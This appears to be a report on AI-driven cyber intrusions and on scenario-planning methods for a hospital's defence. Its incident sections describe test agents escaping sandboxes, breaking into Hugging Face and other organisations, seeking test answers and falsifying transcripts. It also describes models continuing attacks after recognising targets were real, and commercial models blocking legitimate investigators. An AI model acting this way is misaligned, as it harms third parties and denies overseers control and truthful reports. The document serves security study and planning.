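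In the spring of 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data sets, hosted a repository posing as the work of the AI developer OpenAI. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) reports that the repository delivered password-stealing malware to 244,000 users. Hugging Face removed it after the security company HiddenLayer raised the alarm. The figure probably counts downloads, and automated systems can download a file many times, so far fewer people may have been infected.

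The main unknown for the hospital is how many others are affected at the same time. If a shared component fails, the supplier's engineers and neighbouring hospitals will all be busy with the same emergency.

### Three causes of an AI-driven intrusion

AI systems have also carried out attacks, and four cases from 2025 and 2026 changed what planners can reasonably assume. People may have misused the AI, a developer may have set up a test badly, or the AI may have gone beyond its authority. Each cause calls for different precautions, and more than one can be present. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Judged by the available evidence, the four cases look like this:

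| Case | Misuse by people | Fault in the test set-up | Unauthorised conduct by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Main cause | No test involved | Little sign |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | No sign | Contributing cause | Main cause |
| Anthropic's three incidents, 2026 | No sign | Main cause | Contributing cause |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | No sign | Probable, but details are scarce | Probable, on OpenAI's account |

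### Espionage with human operators

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The company noticed the activity in mid-September, closed the accounts and warned the victims it could identify.

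People bear the responsibility, because they chose the targets and deceived the model about the purpose of the work. The share of the work done by the model overstates its independence, since approving a target is a larger decision than scanning it. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic released few technical details that outsiders could verify, but its account gave planners a reason to stop assuming that the number of simultaneous intrusions depends on how many skilled people an attacker employs.

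### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Such agents are language models that can run commands and use other software. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks in which an agent had to break into a program and retrieve a secret code. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some may have had no solution. OpenAI (2026) says it had reduced the models' refusals to measure their full ability. It ran them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without direct access to the internet.

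The agents were supposed to work alone, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, also copied some private test data.

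The agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in software on OpenAI's network. They then found Hugging Face passwords that users had exposed online, and exploited further flaws to run commands on the platform's servers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a reconstruction of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The agents obtained passwords for databases and cloud services, and reached what Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) calls a limited set of internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or data sets.

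Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using a language model that sorts security alerts, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Its engineers first asked commercial AI models to analyse the attacker's logs, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The engineers switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. A scenario that simply gives defenders "access to AI" would miss this problem. The hospital's engineers might discover during an attack that their AI provider's safeguards block them from analysing the evidence.

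OpenAI took longer to understand what was happening. Between 13 and 19 July, its agents also gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. OpenAI began investigating after a security alert on 19 July and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they were already invalid.

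Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The people handling a related server failure in early July did not realise the messages were important. They rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, and allowed testing to resume.

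OpenAI attributes the breach to both its safeguards and its models, and the evidence supports both explanations. Impossible tasks clearly mattered, since 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved. OpenAI also did not monitor the models' written reasoning in this test. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. In a later test, the instructions and controls from its public products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them after it knew what to look for.

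The badly designed test contributed to the attack, but the models' conduct was the main cause, because no person had ordered the attack and at least some agents had recognised that it was unauthorised. In their written reasoning, some agents described the attack as outside their task and then continued, while others called it unethical and refused. On the day the attack spread, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the shared message board quickly joined in. That percentage does not describe agents in general, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands and only a small part of them ever used the board.

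The agents' motive is less certain. OpenAI first stated that they wanted the test answers, whereas Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored. The agents had assumed that the scoring included a second check, which OpenAI's version did not have, so the attack did not raise their scores. The outside investigation is the best independent evidence available, but it lasted only six working days on OpenAI's premises, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

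The case also shows that the hospital's threat model has no entry for an agent that breaks in while working on an unrelated task and gains nothing from the break-in.

### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Across six of these runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

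Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote RAND's study of the theft of model weights, so expertise in security did not prevent a basic mistake.

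The first incident involved four runs of Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and the model attacked the real company, taking passwords and reaching a database with several hundred rows of business data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company unconnected with the exercise, and the model used stolen passwords to go further into that company's systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

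Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. That is mostly fair, because the models had orders to attack something, a false description of their surroundings and an open connection, and they used simple techniques against weakly protected systems. Yet in all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real but continued anyway. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. The research model stopped once it identified its target as real. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot conclude from three incidents with different tasks that newer models behave better.

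The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, halted its cyber tests the same day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. It managed to reach two of them, and neither had detected anything. Hugging Face caught its intruder within days, but these organisations might never have known about theirs. A scenario in which every victim detects the attack would be too optimistic.

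### Access to Australia's Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics in a data portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI learned of the breach in August, while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack. It notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by writing to a publicly listed email address. The Australian prime minister disclosed the breach publicly later that month.

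OpenAI says the model was searching for answers during an evaluation and did not access personal health records. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, some of it non-public. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the Medicare breach was "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, but conceded that it should have told those affected much sooner. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that show delays in Canberra too.

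The conduct appears unauthorised, and OpenAI groups it with incidents in which agents took actions that nobody intended. But the public evidence on its cause comes mainly from OpenAI, without an outside review like the one by Wijk and colleagues. It is therefore hard to judge how much of the fault lies with the model and how much with a test that let it reach government websites.

By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, and more cases may follow because it was still reviewing tests back to November 2025. The review covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than US$500,000 a day. Not all of the incidents were as serious as the breach at Hugging Face, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it had found no further cases involving Australian websites.

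Delays like the one in Australia are common. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a list, compiled by the cybersecurity company Manifold Security, of 59 publicly reported incidents in which AI agents did harm that their operators had not intended. The median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days. Only 24 percent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12 percent gave the exact model and version. For most of the known cases, outsiders therefore cannot reliably tell a faulty test from unauthorised conduct. The list leaves out unreported incidents, so it can't show how often agents cause harm. In a realistic scenario for the hospital, managers would have to decide whether to disconnect their systems weeks before anyone could tell them who or what had broken in.

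## Building a set of scenarios from uncertain factors

The managers of the hypothetical hospital now have a long list of uncertain factors. Attacks could take days or minutes, criminals may or may not get the strongest models, and an intruder may be able to fool the software that guards the network. Ten factors with only two possible states each would give 1,024 combinations, which is too many to test a plan against. Planners need a way to narrow these to a handful without losing the ones that matter.

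Scenario planners commonly use three methods. A two-by-two grid uses two factors and leaves out the rest. Morphological analysis keeps more factors and removes inconsistent combinations. The Delphi method collects experts' judgements separately, usually over several rounds, and can supply the factors for the other two methods.

### The two-by-two grid

To build a scenario grid, planners first list the drivers, the forces that could change the outcome. As *Definitions of 12 Essential Futures Tools and the Scenario Planning Framework* describes, they plot each driver by its impact and uncertainty. They treat those that rate high on both as critical uncertainties. They choose two of these as the grid's axes, define opposite ends for each and cross them to produce four futures. They then describe each future, name it and work out what it would mean for their organisation. The grid is the basic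 scenario method in *The Futures Toolkit*, a manual from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science). An accompanying workshop worksheet allows 45 to 60 minutes for choosing the axes.

The main advantage of using two axes is that busy people can remember the four resulting scenarios and see how they differ. But the scenarios leave out every other factor or hold it fixed. If the hospital chose attack speed and its budget as the axes, none of the four scenarios would cover whether an intruder can fool the software.

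A grid also works badly when its two factors move together. Suppose the managers cross the speed of attacks with the attackers' use of AI. Fast attackers will probably use a lot of AI, so it will be hard to write a plausible scenario for fast attackers who use none. Even a consistent grid can be useless, as Pierre Wack found when his first four scenarios at Shell only restated uncertainties that everyone knew about.

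### Morphological analysis

In morphological analysis, planners list several factors and give each a few possible states. A scenario takes one state from each factor, so the number of possible scenarios is the product of the number of states for each factor. Planners then check whether each state of one factor could coexist with each state of every other factor, and delete the scenarios that contain an incompatible pair. They choose a few of the remaining scenarios to write up.

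Checking pairs of states saves a lot of work when there are many factors. Nine factors with two states each give 512 combinations but only 144 pairs. Deleting one pair removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. If that deletion is a mistake, readers of the finished scenarios have no reason to notice that those futures are missing.

### How the British government reached five futures

The Government Office for Science combined morphological analysis with expert workshops for its first set of AI scenarios in 2023, as its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes. Research and workshops produced a list of 27 uncertainties, which the team grouped into five broad ones: what AI can do, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. The team then described two plausible but extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It checked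 every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that seemed especially implausible or incoherent. Experts voted on the remaining 13 to help the team pick five that were diverse and interesting enough to develop into full narratives.

Each of these steps made the task manageable but had drawbacks. Grouping 27 uncertainties into five hid some of them. The team put the misuse of AI under "level and distribution of use", along with public opinion and professional skills, but its descriptions of high and low use never mention misuse. A ministry worried about cyberattacks would have to add misuse back.

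The team called reducing each uncertainty to two extremes an "unrealistically binary simplification". The team restored some of the detail when it wrote the narratives, but only after it had chosen which extremes to combine. If the hospital did the same with software autonomy, it would compare software that needs approval for every action with fully autonomous software, and leave out bounded autonomy, which it is most likely to choose.

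In the vote, experts looking for interesting futures may also overlook a dull one that would make a plan fail, such as a decade of slow attacks and shrinking budgets. GO-Science acknowledges that it worked quickly to finish the scenarios before the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and that it may have missed evidence or perspectives. It consulted more than 70 experts for the scenarios and a companion paper, but consulting many people does not make up for giving them too little time to disagree.

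Finally, the team left out largely benign futures because it wanted to put policies under strain. In the GO-Science table that scores the five finished scenarios from 1 to 5, none scores above 3 for global cooperation. A policy that depended on close cooperation between countries would therefore look bad in every scenario, partly because of how the team chose them.

### What changed in the 2026 edition

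In its June 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science kept the broad approach but moved to six uncertainties: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. It separated labour displacement from adoption in response to peer reviewers' comments, because AI can spread widely without replacing many workers.

The security factor covers both whether AI stays under human control and how effectively malicious people exploit it, so the hospital would have to score these separately too. A developer could keep firm control of its models while criminals used them successfully, or lose control of them while criminals had little success, and a middling combined score would fit both cases.

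The office now scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5, which allows for outcomes between the extremes. The ends of the scale are relative, so a score of 1 for capability still means AI much more capable than today's, and a 5 for security still leaves some malicious use. The scores are also less exact than they look. For the slowest of the five futures, the main text gives distribution a 3, but an annex explains why the office raised the same score from 1 to 2.

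Six five-point scales give 15,625 combinations, far too many for experts to vote on. The office appears to have revised its earlier scenarios by judgement instead of eliminating combinations afresh. For example, it lowered one scenario's capability score from 3 to 1 to turn it into a slowdown, and merged two others. It also added a more favourable future that scores 5 for cooperation, which fills the gap in the first set. Revision is quicker than starting again and lets ministries compare the two editions, but a combination wrongly rejected in 2023 is unlikely to be reconsidered.

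The scenarios contain no policy response from the British government, so a ministry can add its own policy to each one and see what changes. This would be difficult if the scenarios already included a rival policy. But the omission makes them less realistic the further they run, because the government would respond to a wave of attacks long before 2030. The 2023 report concedes that it is implausible to imagine the government doing nothing. The hospital should likewise leave its own decision about automatic disconnection out of its scenarios, so that it can add that decision to each one and see what changes.

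The office also gives no probabilities. If it had called one future 60 percent likely, on little evidence, many ministries would have planned for that one and ignored the rest. Without probabilities, though, readers may assume that all five futures are equally likely or assign their own probabilities. A ministry that can fund only one precaution also gets no help in deciding which future to prepare for first.

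### Exclusions in a larger set

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, applied morphological analysis to more factors in its *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. CFG listed 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and kept nine that were fairly independent of each other. It dropped the rest because they either act mainly through another factor or are mostly consequences of other factors.

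One of the upstream factors was whether AI companies can protect their models and research secrets from criminals and other thieves outside government. CFG reasoned that theft matters mainly because it spreads powerful models and helps rivals catch up. That is defensible in a study of AI in general, but it means the scenarios no longer include a factor that is central to work on AI security.

Each of the nine remaining factors is a yes-or-no question with a fairly exact definition. A "narrow" American lead over China, for instance, means less than one year. This precision makes CFG's exclusions easier to examine than the British office's. CFG checked triplets of states as well as pairs, since three states can be incompatible even when any two of them are compatible.

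Some of CFG's exclusions are predictions about behaviour. For example, it rules out an all-out AI race between the American and Chinese governments unless AI can already speed up AI research, arguing that AI would not otherwise become urgent enough for national security. This prediction is open to doubt, since governments have started expensive races for weaker reasons.

Another exclusion rests on an assumption about which country leads, although it looks purely logical. Unless there is an international agreement, CFG rules out combining a developer that leads all its competitors by at least a year with a narrow American lead over China. These two conditions contradict each other if the leading developer is American, but not if it is Chinese, because the best American developer would then be behind.

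CFG also leaves out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, and says this is "not because it is unlikely". It considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the set small. Readers therefore cannot use the scenarios to examine whether open models might help defenders more than attackers. The code printed beside the explanation describes the opposite case, in which safeguards against misuse fail, so anyone who repeated the analysis from the code would exclude the wrong futures.

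Together with a fourth exclusion, these rules would cut the 512 combinations to 210. CFG then grouped the remaining combinations into ten narratives by judging which differences were important enough to change a decision.

### The Delphi method

In a Delphi study, a panel of experts separately answer a list of questions. The organisers summarise the answers, and the experts may revise theirs after seeing the summary. This repeats until the answers settle or the remaining disagreement is clear. Mattioli and Malatras (2024), in *Foresight Cybersecurity Threats for 2030*, explain that the aim is to gather expert opinion without letting dominant individuals sway the group. The output is usually a ranking or a set of estimates, which someone still has to turn into scenarios.

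The typical failure is that panel members move towards the group's answer without a good reason. Suppose five people at the hospital estimate how long an intruder would need to reach the patient records, and answer 20, 30, 30, 45 and 600 minutes. After seeing the summary, the last person lowers the estimate to 60. The estimates are now much closer together, but that person may have been the only one who knew the records sit behind a separate login. Organisers should therefore ask people with unusual answers to explain them before the next round.

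Mattioli and Malatras wrote their report for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. In autumn 2023, ENISA used a Delphi survey to review a list of threats from the year before. The survey ran online for about two weeks in "real time", meaning that participants could revisit a single questionnaire instead of answering in separate rounds. Of the 33 experts ENISA invited, 24 logged in at least once, but only 13 completed the whole survey and returned to it more than twice. Ten experts and practitioners then met online to revise the agency's trends and scenarios.

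The panel scored each threat from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and ENISA multiplied the two averages. Attacks on the software supply chain came first with 17.71 points, and a shortage of skilled staff came second with 17.20. Attacks that AI disrupts or enhances came 16th of 21, with 9.78.

Multiplying impact by likelihood works for ranking priorities but is a poor way to choose factors for scenarios. Scenario planners look for high impact and high *uncertainty*, so a threat that experts place in the middle of the likelihood scale may be a good one to explore. AI-enhanced attacks, for example, scored 3.19 for likelihood but ranked near the bottom of the list. The experts agreed unusually closely about that likelihood in 2023, but they could all have been wrong.

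One participant objected that rating the likelihood of known threats creates blind spots for new ones that come from outside the current frame of reference. The objection is strong because the panel began with a list that ENISA already had. Participants proposed four additions, but the final ranking did not include them.

### Who gets asked

CRANE, a British research network for cybersecurity, ran a larger exercise to decide which research to fund. The team gathered more than 80 technologies from consultancies' forecasts, government papers, patent analysis and similar sources, and cut them to 63 (Joinson, Ryan and colleagues, 2026, *Technology Trends and Horizon-Scanning Report 1*). In the first Delphi round, experts ranked the technologies within groups by their likely impact on cybersecurity over ten years. Of the 89 people who started, 44 finished, or 45 according to the slides in Joinson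 (2026), *Navigating Uncertain Futures*.

The team kept 32 technologies for a second round, in which 26 people scored how much research each one needed and how far adversaries could exploit it. Because these questions were new, the round could not show whether experts changed their minds after learning what others thought. CRANE's version is therefore closer to two linked surveys than to a classic Delphi study. The team then held two workshops in London, where 21 and 19 participants combined technologies with social problems in "what if" questions and traced the consequences. The team drew seven themes and five research gaps from the results but did not write a fixed set of scenarios.

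CRANE recruited mainly through mailing lists and its researchers' own contacts. All but one of the first-round respondents worked in Britain, most were academics, and only one came from industry. Such a group is well placed to identify open research problems but less likely to know how a hospital restores forty machines at night. Some respondents may also have hoped to apply for the funding that the results would shape. Joinson and colleagues collected no information about participants' backgrounds in the second round. The slides give a total of 71 expert participants, which is the sum of the two rounds, but people from the first round were invited back, so some may have been counted twice.

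Small design choices can also affect the results. CRANE told participants to leave a technology in its original position if they could not decide, so the organisers' initial order may have influenced the final ranking. For the later analysis, the team had the AI model Claude play two separate coders and score how strongly each research gap mattered to each theme. The two sets of scores agreed almost perfectly (0.953, where 1 is complete agreement). But because both sets came from the same model, they were not independent, so the human researcher's check of the scores was the more valuable safeguard.

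CFG instead excluded people with direct ties to industry, to keep commercial interests out. Its 20 experts came from universities, civil society and government, and included three of CFG's own senior fellows and several people from organisations that write scenarios or forecasts about advanced AI. CFG's examples of their fields include AI forecasting, Chinese AI policy, American national security and biological risks, but not cyber defence. The experts also commented on drafts after CFG had selected the factors. They persuaded the team to add a long standoff, as well as war, as a possible outcome of an arms race, but a factor missing from the drafts would have been harder to notice.

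Each of these projects drew its participants largely from the organisers' contacts, and the busiest practitioners were probably the least likely to have time to take part. Recruiting more people from the same mailing list would not correct that. The hospital could do better cheaply by asking a night nurse, a laboratory manager, a scanner engineer and someone from the ambulance service to name their own factors before they see the security team's list.

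### Twenty-four futures for the hospital

Suppose the hospital does this and settles on four factors.

| Factor | Possible states |
|---|---|
| Speed of attackers | Human, machine |
| Autonomy of other organisations' defences | Approval, bounded, full |
| Integrity of the defending model | Sound, manipulable |
| Access to strong AI models | Restricted, open |

The states need definitions so that people don't argue about what the terms mean. The managers decide that attackers work at machine speed if they can go from stealing the first password to encrypting records before an on-call engineer can respond. A defending model is sound if attackers who adapt to it rarely fool it, and manipulable otherwise. The second factor covers only *other* organisations because the hospital's own level of autonomy is the decision the scenarios should test.

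The four factors give 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. The managers find two pairs of values that seem impossible. They first rule out human-speed attackers with open access to strong models, because criminals who can download such models will surely use them to work faster. That removes 6 combinations (three levels of autonomy times two states of integrity) and leaves 18.

They then rule out combinations that pair human-speed attackers with full autonomy elsewhere, because no organisation would accept the risks of full autonomy if its staff had time to approve each action. Four combinations contain this pair, but two of them also have open access and were already ruled out, so removing the other two leaves 16.

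| | Human-speed attackers | Machine-speed attackers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Without human speed and open access | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Also without human speed and full autonomy | 4 | 12 | 16 |

Machine-speed attackers appeared in half of the combinations at the start and appear in three-quarters of them now, because the managers removed only combinations with slow attackers. The change reflects no new information about attackers. A careless reader of the final list could conclude that fast attacks are three times as likely as slow ones, but the number of combinations that include a type of attacker does not measure its probability.

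### Two exclusions that could be wrong

Neither exclusion follows from the definitions. Both depend on what people would choose to do, and people might choose otherwise.

Criminals with open access to strong models could still attack slowly. They may want to avoid detection, lack the computing power to run the models well, or earn enough from stolen passwords to see no reason to change. The Government Office for Science makes a similar assumption, that more capable AI leads to wider use, but warns that legal, organisational and cultural barriers could prevent this. Criminal gangs have fewer legal worries, but habits and costs could still hold them back. If this exclusion is wrong and the other is right, 20 combinations remain instead of 16.

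Organisations could also adopt full autonomy against slow attackers because they have nobody to approve the actions. The ENISA panel ranked a shortage of skilled staff second among its threats, and a small clinic without a night shift might leave its defence entirely to software. Others might adopt full autonomy because an insurer demands it or because they expect faster attacks that never come.

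This second mistake could be the more harmful one. When attacks are slow, full autonomy brings little benefit, but its false alarms still close wards. If the managers deleted this combination, they would remove the futures that provide the strongest reasons not to give software more authority. They would then test their plan against a set of scenarios that favours automation, without anyone having argued for it.

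The managers can guard against this without keeping all 24 combinations if they write down the reason for each exclusion and the observation that would reverse it. For example, a report of clinics running fully autonomous defences against ordinary, slow ransomware gangs would be enough to restore the second pair.

### Reducing the set to four

Sixteen futures are still too many to discuss in a meeting, so the managers reduce them to a grid of two factors. They choose the speed of attackers and the integrity of the defending model because these affect the decision most directly. Speed determines whether an engineer has time to approve a disconnection, and integrity determines whether the software can safely act without that approval.

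| | The defending model is sound | The defending model is manipulable |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-speed attackers** | Engineers have time to approve each action, and the software gives them good advice. | Engineers have time to check, but an intruder can hide from the software or fake an infection. |
| **Machine-speed attackers** | Waiting for approval could cost the hospital its records, but the software usually acts correctly. | Waiting is dangerous, and so is acting, because an intruder can turn the software against the wards. |

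All four futures remain after the exclusions. The two human-speed futures each represent 2 of the 16 combinations, and the two machine-speed futures each represent 6. The futures have plain descriptions because a dramatic name could make one seem more likely than the others.

The two axes are not fully independent, because an attacker who works at machine speed can try many more ways of fooling the software in one night. Fast attackers and a manipulable model may well occur together, which is a reason to prepare carefully for the lower right-hand box, but not to drop its neighbours. The left-hand column may also be optimistic for defenders built on language models, because adaptive attackers easily beat most of the published defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested. The managers still need that column, because the difference between the two columns shows how much it is worth paying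 for a model that is harder to fool.

The grid leaves out access to strong models and the autonomy of other organisations' defences. Access matters largely because it affects the speed of attackers, so the grid already covers most of its effect, although open access could also let intruders practise on a copy of the hospital's own model. Leaving out other organisations' behaviour matters more. If every hospital in the region disconnects its machines in the same hour, there may be nowhere to send patients, however well this hospital's software works. Once a plan has passed in all four futures, the managers should test it again with the assumption that neighbouring hospitals' defences are fully autonomous.

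## What the published scenarios say

The hospital's four futures concern one network and one decision, while published scenarios describe whole countries and industries. Unlike a grid, published scenarios also describe a sequence of events, in which people respond to a change and their response causes the next change. Most depend on an assumption that, if false, would mean the events would not follow from one another. Managers who find that assumption can judge whether the scenario applies to them.

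### One defender for everyone

In 2018, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and CNA, an American research organisation, developed a set of scenarios for cybersecurity in 2025. In one, "Trust Us", attacks have become so damaging that companies hand their security to SafetyNet, a network of AIs that detects intrusions and patches systems without human involvement. Crime falls, but surveillance grows because SafetyNet has to monitor every system it protects. Eventually, states find and exploit a flaw that SafetyNet cannot detect.

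The scenario depends on all the companies sharing the same blind spot. If half of them used a different defender, or kept engineers who checked samples of SafetyNet's work, someone might notice the intruders. The scenario also depends on the intruders staying quiet. Criminals who found the flaw would probably reveal it by using it for extortion, whereas a spy agency has good reason to avoid raising the crime figures.

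In this scenario, the hospital's own statistics could mislead it, because a month without recorded incidents could mean either that the software had stopped every attack or that it had missed one completely. Looking back at the Berkeley scenarios, Merrill and Weber (2025) credit them with anticipating rapid technological disruption but note that they missed how ransomware would evolve.

### An arms race without clear culprits

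*Alternate cybersecurity futures* (Watts, Jensen and colleagues, 2019) presents three scenarios developed for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Chris Whyte's scenario, "AI and Insecurity for All", begins with narrow AI (systems that are very good at particular tasks) making attacks faster and letting more people carry them out. Governments see a way to gain new capabilities without the expense of developing physical weapons, and begin an arms race. Whyte expects limits on the spread of these tools to be almost impossible to create or enforce.

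Companies and governments build AI defences too, but Whyte argues that defenders gain less because their task is "more inductive". He presumably means that a defender has to infer a whole campaign from scattered signs, while an attacker can see whether an attempt worked. Attack tools that adapt as they run also make it harder to reconstruct what happened, and uncertainty about who attacked, and why, becomes permanent. In a crisis, officials who find a strange intrusion must decide whether it misfired or conceals a second attack, and Whyte thinks they will increasingly assume that it conceals one. The scenario ends in lasting suspicion, without any single catastrophe.

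He compares this to the Byzantine Generals' Problem, a puzzle from computer science. Several generals surround a city and must agree on a plan, but they can communicate only by messenger and some of them may be traitors. With ordinary spoken messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only under this condition:

**number of generals > 3 × number of traitors**

One traitor can therefore prevent agreement in a group of three but not in a group of four. The NATO workshop's idea is to run three versions of a defending agent and let the majority decide. If the three had to agree by exchanging messages, an intruder who controlled one of them could stop the other two from agreeing.

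Whyte's comparison is somewhat too pessimistic, because the loyal generals can agree despite any number of traitors if nobody can forge a message. Digital signatures could likewise ensure that the hospital's sound agents reach the same decision, but those agents could all still be wrong about the intruder.

The arms race can turn out in four ways, depending on who leads the development of AI and whether the internet stays open.

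| | Open global internet | Internet divided along national lines |
|---|---|---|
| **States lead** | Shared problems with crime help states agree on limits to automated operations, and deterrence works to some extent. | Rival blocs guard their AI closely and use it to subvert each other. |
| **Industry leads** | Security companies sell protection inside closed, proprietary networks, which makes cooperation between states harder. | Internet companies come under public pressure to stop armies and spies from using their networks. |

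The most hopeful scenario combines state control of the technology with an open internet. Whyte reasons that states on an open internet use AI less politically and all suffer from AI-enabled crime, which gives them room to coordinate. When the internet is divided, state control leads to subversion instead. Where industry leads on an open internet, the spread of custom-built defences makes it harder for rival states to cooperate. The hopeful outcome still depends on governments wanting limits more than an advantage.

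### Two blocs, or a few companies

*Cybersecurity scenarios 2035*, from Finland's transport and communications agency, Traficom, draws on more than 200 experts to describe four futures. The most relevant to autonomous cyber defence is "Two Realms". In this scenario, the United States tries to free itself from supply chains that depend on China, and the world's digital infrastructure splits into two blocs. The European Union fails to build enough technology of its own and relies on American systems and monitoring. Governments then put security before privacy and have large service providers monitor their users. By 2035, essential services depend on AI control, and attack and defence are both autonomous, which leaves very little time to respond.

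In "Two Realms", rivalry pushes both blocs to remove people from decisions, because neither can risk being slower than the other. The scenario assumes that smaller countries have no third supplier, so a Finnish hospital that chose a defender would also be choosing a bloc, and might lose its security updates in a dispute between governments. Traficom does not state whether attackers or defenders would win at these speeds, so the scenario is more useful for testing dependence on a supplier than for testing the defence itself.

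In "Data Empires", trade continues because large technology companies keep supply chains running. Regulators cannot keep up with the technology, and the companies gradually take over decisions that governments used to make. They protect their own data and their wealthy customers best, while everyone else may get poor basic protection. Regulators could interrupt this sequence if they were able to enforce a decent minimum level of protection for all customers. Otherwise, the hospital's security would depend on its budget, even if excellent defences existed.

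In "Fragmentation", organisations adopt AI too fast and without adequate control. Leaks and manipulation follow, and people lose trust. Organisations become cautious, while attackers keep using AI aggressively. Yet dependence on the largest suppliers grows, because nobody else can keep a country's digital services running. In "Torchbearer", the European Union sets strict standards, builds more of its own technology and introduces AI more slowly. Threats persist but become manageable, although some people see the controls as censorship.

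Traficom expects the worst situations to arise when several weaknesses occur together: autonomous systems, centralised infrastructure, links between digital and physical equipment, unreliable identities and a lack of controls. A hospital could easily have all five. For example, it might share a remote service with neighbouring hospitals, and the service's software might disconnect bedside monitors on its own after accepting an intruder's faked login, without any further check.

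### When defence keeps pace and when it does not

Two of the futures in the Government Office for Science's 2026 set, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", give AI the same abilities. In both, progress slows after 2028, but AI already outperforms experts in cybersecurity and writes nearly all code. Defence keeps pace in "Slow Burn" but falls behind in "Open Frontier".

"Slow Burn" starts with shortages of computing power and specialised data, and with the limits of current AI designs. A fall in the market makes investors more careful. Legal worries and public opposition lead organisations to give AI systems little access and autonomy. Attackers use AI widely, but defenders use it to find and fix flaws, and new software contains far fewer security bugs. States still attack each other often, but strong defences keep these attacks from escalating seriously. AI agents occasionally delete documents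 or fall under an intruder's control, with limited consequences.

In "Open Frontier", geopolitical conflict interrupts the supply of computing power. Businesses turn to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download. These models nearly catch up with the best closed ones. Users can easily remove the safeguards, and nobody can monitor how they use the models. Companies nevertheless give such systems considerable access. Criminals and states automate campaigns that last for weeks and disrupt critical infrastructure, and operators sometimes lose control of their own systems.

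Comparing the two scenarios does not prove that open models favour attackers, because adoption and relations between states also differ between them. Open models also become more competitive in "Slow Burn", though to a smaller degree. "Open Frontier" explains clearly why attackers benefit from open models, but much less clearly why defenders with the same models fall behind. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that open models can help defenders too, since the company's engineers could analyse the evidence quickly only after they switched from commercial models to an open one.

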